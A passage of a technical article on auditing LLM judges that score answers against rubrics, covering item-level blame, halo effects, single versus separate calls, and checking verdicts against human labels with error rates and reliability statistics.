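The values add up to 1, which represents the whole failure. The dose and the temperature each get ½, even though the author considered the dose twice as important, because the all-must-pass rule ignores weights. If three items failed, the Banzhaf value, which averages over all smaller rubrics instead of all orders, would give each ¼ and leave a quarter of the failure unassigned.

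The formula also works for rubrics with several all-must-pass groups, such as those in ProRubric. If an answer fails two items in a group worth 9 points, each failed item accounts for 4.5 of the lost points. If only one item fails, it accounts for all 9.

Calculating these values takes one pass through the stored verdicts and no further calls to the judge. The calculation assumes that the judge would give the same verdict on an item if other items were missing from the prompt. Asgari and colleagues found that 2.1% to 3.5% of verdicts changed between shorter and longer versions of a checklist, about as many as changed when they repeated the same checklist (0% to 3.2%).

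If someone has also labelled each answer as acceptable or flawed, the values can be added up across answers. An item's catch credit is its total over the flawed answers, and its false-fail blame is its total over the acceptable ones. It has a unique catch when it is the only item that fails a flawed answer. Suppose a paediatrician has labelled six fever replies:

| Reply | Label | Failed items | Value of each |
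|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flawed | warning signs | 1 |
| 2 | flawed | warning signs, dose | ½ |
| 3 | flawed | dose, active ingredient, temperature | ⅓ |
| 4 | acceptable | temperature | 1 |
| 5 | acceptable | temperature, plain language | ½ |
| 6 | acceptable | none | – |

The items' totals are:

| Item | Catch credit | Unique catches | False-fail blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 1.50 | 1 | 0 |
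| Correct dose | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Same active ingredient | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the temperature | 0.33 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Plain language | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The credits add up to the three flawed replies that the rubric caught, apart from rounding, and the blame adds up to the two acceptable replies that it failed. Deleting the warning signs item would let reply 1 pass. Deleting the temperature item would correctly let reply 4 pass, and the rubric would still catch all three flawed replies, but reply 5 would still fail for its language.

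Deleting only the dose item would change no result either, because other items also fail replies 2 and 3. That would be a poor reason to delete it, because if the active ingredient and temperature items were deleted first, only the dose item would catch reply 3. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the values after every accepted change. They also warn that a credit of zero means only that no labelled answer contained anything for the item to catch.

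These values divide the formula's result among the items and do not show that any verdict was right. If the judge missed a correct dose in a footnote, the dose item would still receive its full share of the failure. An item can receive high blame because it is unreasonable or because the judge misapplied a reasonable item, and only checking the verdicts can distinguish the two.

### Rubric content, judge models and self-review

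Asgari and colleagues used these values to find out why some rubrics fail so many good answers. Their main test used reports from an AI agent that looks for security problems in a cloud system. They invented 12 such systems and planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct. Three Claude models judged the reports.

One rubric had six hand-written items per system, and another had twelve items written by a language model. With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, both caught every flawed report, but they treated the 24 correct reports very differently:

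| Correct reports that passed | Hand-written items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Same items as one paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each item scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| Checklist, range across three judges | 95.8–100% | 0–4.2% |

Changing the judge made little difference. The generated items were strict because they required things the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The judge mattered more when the rubric was vague. On a generic five-point scale where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. All three judges belong to one model family, so their agreement on specific items might not extend to other models.

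Under the all-must-pass rule, small error rates on individual items compound. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, independently of the others, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct answers pass. On another generated rubric, allowing one "no" raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the same items and verdicts.

The Shapley values traced the problem to the generated rubric. On a larger set of 108 reports, of which 36 were correct, its 92 items received blame equivalent to 34 reports, while the 72 hand-written items received blame equivalent to only 1. Overall accuracy could have hidden this difference, because a rubric that fails almost everything looks accurate when most answers in the test set are flawed. The generated rubric would be 89% accurate if 90% of the reports were flawed, but only 52% accurate if half were.

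The researchers then had language models review the rubrics for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds. Two runs with Opus lowered the hand-written rubric's pass rate for correct reports from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%, mainly by adding requirements such as advice on fixing the problems. A second rubric, which a model had revised after seeing 36 labelled reports, included an open-ended item on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this item for nearly every system, and the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other.

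Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any false-fail blame. The second number is low partly because the starting rubrics had little blame to remove. The 78 deleted items with a unique catch are stronger evidence that the models could not tell which items were necessary.

One of the revised rubrics also shows why catch credit is unreliable by itself. Three of its items failed all nine reports on a cloud storage system, including the three correct ones, yet these items had the highest catch credit in the rubric. They even shared the credit for a report whose only flaw was that it didn't mention some old access keys. No item in the rubric asked about those keys, so the report failed for unrelated reasons. The problem was visible in the items' blame, which was one full report each.

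Asgari and colleagues turned the values into rules for accepting revisions. A revision may not delete an item with a unique catch or add one with any blame. The rules kept the hand-written rubric from becoming much stricter, and 83.3% to 100% of correct reports passed. They didn't protect the open-ended item, because each system had only one report with an unexpected omission, and the researchers withheld each report's label when testing the rules on it. Freezing all items that came from people or labelled examples solved this, and the combined rules kept nine of ten revised rubrics within five points of their starting quality.

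### Ten items or one paragraph

Turning a checklist into a paragraph hardly changed the results for the security reports, but it did change them on RAGTruth, a set of answers and news summaries in which people had marked unsupported statements. Asgari and colleagues tested 160 responses, half of them faithful to their sources. A judge without a rubric passed 80.6% of the faithful responses. With a checklist of generated items, it passed 77.5% with three items, 55.6% with six, and 41.2% with ten. When the same ten items were written as one paragraph, the judge passed 75.0%.

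Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed the strictest item, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, which the human annotators had accepted. Asgari and colleagues attribute the paragraph's higher pass rate to aggregation, because a judge that reads the items together can pass an answer despite one borderline inference. The judge may also have applied each item less strictly when the items were in a paragraph. It recorded no item verdicts in that format, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

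A developer who needs item verdicts can keep the checklist and correct its items instead. After a model revised the ten items using 48 labelled responses, the pass rate for faithful responses in a separate test set rose from 42.9% to 71.4%. The share of unfaithful responses that the checklist caught fell only from 91.1% to 89.3%.

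## Whether item scores given together are separate judgements

An item's arithmetic share of the score is only as informative as the verdict behind it. If a judge forms one general opinion of the fever reply and then fills in five verdicts to match, the formula still divides the score among five items, but the verdicts reflect little more than that one opinion. In the extreme case, the five verdicts always agree and together carry at most 1 bit of information instead of 5.

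### Halo and true correlation

The problem is older than language models. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, discussed ratings of employees at two large industrial companies. Superiors' estimates of the employees' intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly, and about equally for every pair of traits. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let this feeling influence their judgement of every trait, an effect known as halo.

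Correlated scores do not prove halo, because good answers tend to be good in several respects. A writer who knows the correct dose for a child probably also knows the warning signs, so even a perfect judge would often give both items the same verdict. Internal-consistency coefficients rise as items agree with each other, so a high coefficient could come from either a coherent rubric or a judge with strong halo.

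Low correlations between item scores do not rule out halo either, because random error in the scores lowers their correlation. If two qualities have a true correlation of 0.50 but random error makes up 40% of the variance in each score, the scores will correlate at 0.30. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) discusses several studies in which the true correlation exceeded the observed one. An analyst therefore needs some estimate of how good the answers really are before attributing a correlation to the judge.

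### A pre-registered audit of essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) makes such an estimate for student essays, treating 12 language models from four providers as if they were human examiners. The models scored 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam (ENEM) and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. An ENEM essay earns 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies. The models returned all five scores in one short reply, with no room for written reasons, and scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data.

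The audit uses an extension of the Rasch model that handles graded scores and several raters. For essay $n$, judge $j$, competency $d$ and repetition $r$, it compares the probabilities of two neighbouring score levels, $k$ and $k-1$:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the essay's overall quality, $\alpha_j$ the judge's severity, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the competency, $\rho_r$ a small adjustment for the repetition, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching level $k$. The halo estimate then takes five steps:

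1. Fit the model to all the scores, which gives each essay one quality value and each judge one severity value.
2. Calculate the score that the model expects from each judge for each essay and competency.
3. Subtract the expected score from the actual one and standardise the difference. The result is the residual.
4. For each judge, correlate the residuals on one competency with those on another, across all the essays. Five competencies give ten pairs.
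5. Average the ten correlations.

Suppose the model's expected score is 120 points on each of two competencies and the judge gives 160 on both, so both residuals are positive. If the judge often scores both competencies too high, and at other times scores both too low, the residuals correlate and the halo figure rises. Good essays tend to score well on every competency, but this doesn't raise the figure, because the expected scores already include that tendency.

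The subtraction is imperfect. The model gives each essay a single quality value, so two competencies that are related beyond overall quality will have correlated residuals even without halo. A judge with good reason to rate an essay higher than the other judges do will also have positive residuals on every competency, and the method counts this as halo too.

The 12 judges had an average residual halo of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations between their competency scores were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, so using them to measure halo would overstate it.

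Sunkavalli first compared these figures with those of trained people who had rated two sets of ASAP essays. The judges' average exceeded the people's by 0.116, just past the registered margin of 0.10. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on one rubric and the people English essays on another. For a fairer comparison, 11 judges then scored the ASAP essays on the same traits as the people, and one model covered both groups. (The provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth judge.) The direction reversed:

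| Comparison | Judges' residual halo | Trained raters' residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on ENEM, people on ASAP | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Both on ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli considers this comparison the better estimate but the question unresolved, partly because the comparison was made only after the first result was known.

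The human raters' figures are a further reason for caution. Their ratings hadn't changed, yet their halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model also included the judges. This is probably because of how the model estimates an essay's quality. With only two raters, each person's general impression strongly influences the estimate, so little of that impression remains in the residuals. With 11 judges in the same model, the estimate moves towards the judges' view, and a person who disagrees with them about the whole essay appears to have halo. This effect may account for part of the reversal.

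Residual halo figures depend on the rubric, on how strongly the qualities in it are actually correlated, and on which other judges are in the model, so figures from different studies are not comparable. An analyst can still compare the figures from two ways of running the same judges on the same essays.

Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score each competency of 125 ENEM essays in a separate call. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory and did not include the more expensive models. The remaining 0.16 may include true correlation that the model failed to remove, as well as halo that separate calls cannot prevent because the judge still reads the whole essay each time.

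### Item scores depend on the judge and its version

Besides halo, which concerns how a judge's scores relate to each other, the audit found large differences in how high the judges scored. On the 1,000-point ENEM scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. That 219-point gap averages 44 points for each of the five competencies, which is more than a full step. A competency score of 120 from one judge could thus correspond to 160 from another. These differences can't be seen in the correlations with the human scores, which ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across all 12 judges.

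New model versions also shifted the scores. The average total fell by 133 points from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Asking for one overall score instead of five competency scores made some judges harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. An analyst who compares item scores over time needs to record the model version and request format, and to rescore some of the same answers whenever either changes. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit.

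### Counting the independent directions

Another way to look for redundancy is to count the independent patterns of variation in a judge's item scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) does this for 405 answers giving health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each judge rated an answer's clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness in a single call, scoring each 0, 1 or 2.

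Four scores can vary in at most four independent directions. If answers that score high on one quality always score high on the others, a single direction describes everything. The study's measure, effective rank, is the smallest number of directions that together account for at least 95% of the variance:

$$r_{95} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \ge 0.95\right\}$$

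where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, from largest to smallest. Eleven of the 14 untrained judges needed three directions or fewer, while the human ratings needed all four.

If all four scores have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the main direction accounts for $(1+3\rho)/4$ of the variance and each of the others for $(1-\rho)/4$. As the correlation rises, the rank falls from 4 to 3 at 0.80, to 2 at 0.90 and to 1 at about 0.93. The factor correlations in Feuer and colleagues' study of judges exceeded this last level. A judge can thus have a full rank of 4 even though its scores overlap heavily.

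A low rank can also occur without halo. If a judge gives almost every answer a 2 for clarity, clarity adds hardly any variance and the rank drops. This probably affected the study, since the median judge used less than half the spread of the human ratings. Random errors, by contrast, can raise the rank. The human ratings came from a merged pool of 15 people, so their fourth direction could partly be noise.

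A higher rank also doesn't make a judge more accurate, since a judge can make four separate distinctions that people don't care about. Across 40 judges, including trained versions, the correlation between rank and agreement with people was only 0.12.

Adding more judges may not supply the missing information. On a second set of questions, which three people had rated independently, five judges agreed with each other about the naturalness of the language about as much as the people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but their average correlation with the people was only 0.207. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that the average of any number of such judges would still be further from the human ratings than one additional person's ratings. When the question was whether the response met the requirements of the task, which can be checked, the average of two judges was already closer than one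 person's ratings.

### Does an item score add anything to the total?

Educational testing has a more direct way to decide whether part of a test deserves its own score. Exam boards often report "subscores", such as separate results for reading and mathematics, but *Module 32 Subscores I A Statistical Overview* (2025) notes that several in use lack adequate quality. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting guidelines under which a subscore has value if it predicts its own true score with less error than the total score does.

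"True score" has a technical meaning here. It is the average score that someone would receive over many repetitions of the measurement, and the observed score $s$ is the true score $t$ plus a random error. The reliability $\rho_s$ is the share of the variance in $s$ that comes from $t$. The best straight-line prediction of the true score moves the observed score towards the group average $\bar{s}$:

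$$\hat{t} = \bar{s} + \rho_s (s - \bar{s})$$

Compared with guessing the average for everyone, this prediction reduces the mean squared error by the proportion $\rho_s$. A prediction from the total score $x$ reduces it by the squared correlation between $t$ and $x$. The subscore therefore adds value if

$$\rho_s > \text{corr}(t, x)^2$$

In an example from *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025), a subscore has a reliability of 0.59, and the total achieves a reduction of 0.68. The ratio of the first to the second is about 0.9. Because it is below 1, the total is a better guide than the subscore to how a candidate did on that part of the test.

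A judge's item scores can fail in the same way. Take five items with equal variances, a reliability of 0.60 each, and the same true correlation $r$ between every pair. The proportion for the total is

$$\text{corr}(t,x)^2 = \frac{\rho_s(1+4r)^2}{5(1+4r\rho_s)}$$

| True correlation between items | Prediction from the item's own score | Prediction from the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
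| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The top row is the only one where an item score gives more information about that item than the total does. More reliable scores would change the result. With a reliability of 0.90, an item score would add value at a true correlation of 0.7 (0.90 against 0.74), and the two predictions would be almost equal at a true correlation of 0.9.

Two runs of the judge on the same answers are enough to estimate both sides of the comparison, provided that the errors in the runs are independent. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are an item's scores in the two runs and $x_2$ is the total in the second, then

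$$\rho_s = \frac{\text{cov}(s_1,s_2)}{\text{var}(s)}, \qquad \text{corr}(t,x)^2 = \frac{\text{cov}(s_1,x_2)^2}{\text{cov}(s_1,s_2)\,\text{var}(x)}$$

The result of the test depends on which runs are compared. At temperature 0, the setting that removes most randomness from a model's output, one of Sunkavalli's judges gave exactly the same scores every time. Measured from those runs, its reliability would be 1, and nearly every item would pass. A stricter test changes something between runs that shouldn't affect the score, such as the order of the items or the wording of the instructions.

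Halo that persists from run to run becomes part of the true scores and makes them more alike, so the total predicts them better and the test is harder to pass. But a judge that always misreads the dose item in the same way can pass easily, because the test shows only whether an item score contains distinct information, not whether that information is correct.

The test also needs many answers graded on the same items, or at least the same categories of items, because sampling error can decide a close comparison such as 0.60 against 0.65. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method doesn't account for sampling error, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to add significance tests.

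### One call or several

Separate calls reduced halo in Sunkavalli's test, but halo is not the only way in which items affect each other. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from Peking University and Tencent, had judges decide the same items alone and together on up to ten HealthBench items per answer. It then compared both sets of verdicts with those of GPT-4.1:

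| Judge | Verdicts that matched, alone and together | Answers on which every verdict matched | Agreement with GPT-4.1, alone | Agreement with GPT-4.1, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.9% | 22% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.4% | 34% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.7% | 36% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The low figures for whole answers are mostly due to the number of items. If ten independent verdicts each matched 88.7% of the time, all ten would match on only 30% of answers. Each judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time on repeated requests, so ordinary randomness does not explain the changes.

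The study compared scores for items judged alone and with the full list, in shorter and longer lists, in different orders, and alongside items from unrelated conversations. On answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3 32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. When the items were reordered, Qwen3 14B gave fully consistent scores on only 26% of those answers.

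These changes can make item scores less alike as well as more alike. In one case, Qwen3 14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately, but 4 and 2 when it judged them in a joint call. This is the opposite of a halo effect, which makes scores more alike. Weakly correlated scores therefore don't prove that the judge reached them independently.

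The two smallest judges agreed more with GPT-4.1 when they saw all the items together, while the larger two agreed slightly more when they saw one item at a time. The differences are small, the test set probably contained only about 50 conversations, and GPT-4.1 can itself be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that related items may give a judge useful context.

They nevertheless use the separate verdicts as a training target. The judge writes a joint evaluation, and a slowly updated copy of the judge processes each part with only the relevant item in context. Training then brings the judge's predictions closer to the copy's. On the scientific questions, this raised the share of answers with fully matching scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3 8B. On HealthBench, the training did not help Qwen3 32B, and it lowered Qwen3 8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 in both formats, even though the smaller model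 had become more consistent.

Interference may also be much weaker in other judges. In the tests by Asgari and colleagues, for example, checklist length made little difference to Claude models' verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the choice between joint and separate calls did not change their main conclusions about replacing LLM judges with cheaper classifiers. They also report that with separate calls, the cost rises far less than the number of requests does.

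A joint call is a reasonable choice when only the total matters and a modest change in individual verdicts would not affect the decision. Separate calls are the safer starting point when someone will use the verdicts themselves, for example to tell a student what to improve or to calculate item shares. A developer can test whether they are worth the cost on about 100 answers that range from poor to excellent:

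1. Grade every answer twice with joint calls and twice with separate calls, using the same model version and settings.
2. Grade every answer once more with a joint call that lists the items in a different order.
3. Count how many verdicts change between identical runs, between the two orders, and between joint and separate calls.
4. Have people label the verdicts on which joint and separate calls disagree, without telling them which call produced which verdict.

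With five items, this takes 1,300 calls and gives 500 verdicts per run. If about 10 verdicts change between identical runs but 60 change between joint and separate calls, the format clearly matters for this judge. If joint calls also produce many more answers with five identical verdicts, halo is a likely cause.

For yes/no items, the 60 labels are enough to show which format is more accurate, because exactly one of the two verdicts is correct in each disputed case. If people side with the separate call 40 times and the joint call 20 times, separate calls get 20 more of the 500 verdicts right, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the split is 30 to 30, the two formats are equally accurate, and the developer can keep the cheaper joint call.

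## Checking item verdicts against labelled answers

Comparing joint and separate calls shows where a judge's verdicts conflict, but not where it makes the same mistake in both formats. If it misses a dose in a footnote both times, the verdicts agree, and the comparison doesn't reveal that the fever reply should have received 4 more points. To find such errors, an analyst needs labels, which are human verdicts on the same items that the analyst treats as correct.

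### Labelling a sample

Labels give two error rates for each item $j$:

$$\text{false-accept rate}_j = \frac{\text{answers that fail item } j \text{ but that the judge accepts}}{\text{answers that fail item } j}$$

$$\text{false-reject rate}_j = \frac{\text{answers that satisfy item } j \text{ but that the judge rejects}}{\text{answers that satisfy item } j}$$

A false accept gives an answer points it didn't earn, and a false reject withholds points it did earn. (If the item describes a fault, the effect on the score is the reverse.) The analyst can measure both rates in five steps:

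1. Choose questions at random and collect several answers to each, including poor ones.
2. Have two people label every item on every answer, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts.
3. Settle disagreements by going back to the answer, and set aside items that nobody can decide from it.
4. Run the judge on the same answers with the model version, prompt and call format that produce the real scores.
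5. Count the errors on each item, and calculate intervals that allow for answers to the same question sharing errors.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, labelled 2,458 item verdicts on research reports and the logs of coding agents. They first removed about 6% of the items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Two groups then labelled the rest independently and agreed on 90.4% of the items. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item, but most rubrics apply to much shorter texts and would probably take less time to label.

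Of the 18 judges tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding logs (89.4%). Each score averages the judge's accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied items. Human annotators scored about the same against the final labels (94.5% and 90.5%). But a judge's accuracy could vary widely by type of item. On the coding logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on items about planning and 72.1% on items about tool use.

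Agreement on a single item can be much lower than the average. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested *Autorubric* on the RiceChem chemistry answers, 81.0% of the judge's verdicts matched the teaching assistants', but on one item only 5 of 32 did. That item credits students who "partially" explain a relationship between two kinds of energy, and a separate item covers a full explanation. The assistants apparently never credited both, since the weights for that question add up to about 8.9 and no student scored above 7.9. The item's wording may explain the disagreement, because a judge that sees only the "partial" item could reasonably accept a full explanation too.

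Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge does on an easy item. On another RiceChem item, the judge's verdicts were 93.1% accurate, but 27 of the 29 answers satisfied the item, so accepting every answer would have been just as accurate. Two failing answers are too few to measure a false-accept rate. Even if a judge rejects all 10 of 10 failing answers, its true false-accept rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. If it rejects all of 30, the limit drops to about 10%. The sample should therefore include extra answers that are likely to fail the easy items. If each prompt has its own rubric, one item may never have 30 failing answers, and the analyst will then have to pool similar items.

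### What a correlation of 0.92 concealed

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided the need for labelling by constructing answers for which the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Each of 15 science questions had its own checklist of ten elements. Each answer contained a random selection of them, and a missing element was usually replaced by a "distractor", a sentence of similar length that made a different claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned readable verdicts on 180 of the 210 answers.

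The judge's totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.921, and only 85 of its 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) were wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so nearly all of its errors were false accepts. These errors raised the average total by 0.46 points out of 10. The correlation can't show such a shift because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

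The correlation between totals also can't show which items the judge got wrong. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, while 96 items had none. Each item applied to at most 14 answers, so the judge was wrong on at least 36% of its verdicts on those five. If the elements these items check for were absent as often as the average element, the judge accepted them in about four out of five answers that lacked them. The totals still correlated well because the answers differed much more in how many elements they contained than in how many errors the judge made.

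One answer explained how a refrigerator works. It contained five of the ten elements, but the judge gave it six points because it also accepted an item about an expansion valve, which the answer didn't mention. The total is off by only one point, but the arithmetic share of that wrongly accepted item is a sixth of the answer's score.

These errors also made 10% of the judge's pass/fail decisions wrong when the pass mark was six elements. Because the judge was lenient, more answers passed than should have.

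### Margins of error and corrected averages

The false-accept rate of 10.4% has a 95% interval of 5.5% to 15.5%. To calculate the interval, Zhu drew 13 questions at random, allowing repeats, from the 13 with readable verdicts, recalculated the rate from all the answers to the questions drawn, and repeated this 2,000 times. A judge that misreads an item is likely to misread it in several answers to the same question, so treating the roughly 800 verdicts on absent elements as independent would be misleading. It would give an interval of about 8% to 13%, less than half as wide.

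Even the wider interval may be too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that this kind of resampling tends to underestimate uncertainty when there are few groups. Adding questions would therefore help more than adding answers to the same 13. An analyst who wants the error rate of one item, however, still needs more answers to that item's question.

Someone reading a stored record needs to know how often a recorded "yes" is wrong. In Zhu's data, about 84 of 1,075 "yes" verdicts were wrong, or 8%. With the same error rates and a weaker set of answers that satisfied only 20% of the items, 29% would be wrong, because the judge would have more absent elements to accept by mistake.

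Error rates can also correct an average. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the verdicts, the estimated true share is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - \text{FA}}{1 - \text{FA} - \text{FR}}$$

where FA and FR are the false-accept and false-reject rates. If a judge with Zhu's error rates marked 60% of the items in a new set as satisfied, the corrected figure would be 55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both the labelled sample and the new answers. The correction works only if the error rates stay the same on the new answers, and it can't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

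Zhu's error rates are an illustration and shouldn't be applied to other judges. The study tested one model on artificial answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which made the task easier than most real grading.

### Why internal consistency cannot replace labels

Labels are expensive, so developers may be tempted to use a reliability statistic that requires only the judge's own verdicts. A common one for yes/no items is KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson:

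$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ the share of answers that pass item $j$, and $s^2$ the variance of the totals. Like other internal-consistency coefficients, KR-20 rises as items agree. A judge that gave every item on an answer the same verdict would therefore get a 1, however many of those verdicts were wrong. A judge that made no errors would get about 0 if all the answers were equally good and differed only at random in which items they satisfied.

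Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct ones, so the coefficient didn't distinguish the judge from a perfect one. The near-match is partly a coincidence. Independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but the judge tended to make several errors on the same answer, which raised the coefficient.

The choice of answers had a much larger effect. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. KR-20 was nearly the same for a judge with a 10% error rate (0.451) and one with a 20% error rate (0.457) because the second judge graded a more varied set of answers.

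Two other statistics have a similar problem. The dependability index compares how far the answers' underlying scores and their observed scores lie from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on a wider pool of items, from which the rubric is treated as a sample. Neither reaches 1 for a judge that makes no errors:

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
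|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index, pass mark of five | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy, pass mark of five | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that were correct, pass mark of five | 0.928 | 1 |

Feuer and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which extends KR-20 to graded scores, to compare four LLM judges on one benchmark. Zhu points out that using a single benchmark prevents differences between sets of answers from distorting the comparison. But a higher alpha doesn't mean a judge is more accurate, because errors that occur together can raise it.

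Zhu is more critical of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot judge. That study varies the wording of the prompt, which provides information about the judge. But its reliability figure also depends on how much the graded answers differ in quality, so the same judge could fall below 0.7 on one set of answers and above it on another.

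Repeating the judge's run measures the consistency of its verdicts rather than their agreement with labels. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of items across eight runs, and the study measured agreement with experts separately, on more than 3,400 verdicts. Both measurements are necessary because a judge can repeat its mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges with very consistent verdicts often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

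### Why a second judge cannot replace labels

A second judge costs less than human labels, but the two judges may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of human-labelled answers. The decision models are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation.

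The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but they were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether they judged items separately or together.

For each of the seven sets with graded items, the researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best judge's verdict.

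Some of these "errors" are debatable. Among answers labelled by several people, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Raters may also have followed conventions that the item texts didn't state. Either way, checking one model's verdicts against another's would have missed most of these cases.

Disagreement between judges is still useful, because it shows where to label first. For *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the same 2,793 items on reports by three AI research agents. Agreement was lowest on the least important items:

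| Item weight | Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |
| All | 2,793 | 78.5% | 0.532 |

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) similarly found that a judge and people disagreed on a smaller share of mandatory items than of optional ones. But agreement on core items can still be low, with a kappa of only 0.314 on the reports by the highest-scoring agent. Counting each item by its weight, the two judges disagreed about roughly a fifth of the available points.

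In 75% of the 600 disagreements, Gemini accepted an item that Sonnet rejected. Without labels, we can't tell whether Gemini was too lenient or Sonnet too strict. An analyst with limited time could first label a random sample to get unbiased error rates, then use any remaining time to label disputed items with high weights.

### Error rates for each call format

Labels for one call format may not describe another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons between judging items separately and judging the whole rubric at once. Accuracy differed significantly in only four, two in favour of each format. In 16 others, the evidence was strong enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The individual verdicts were much less stable:

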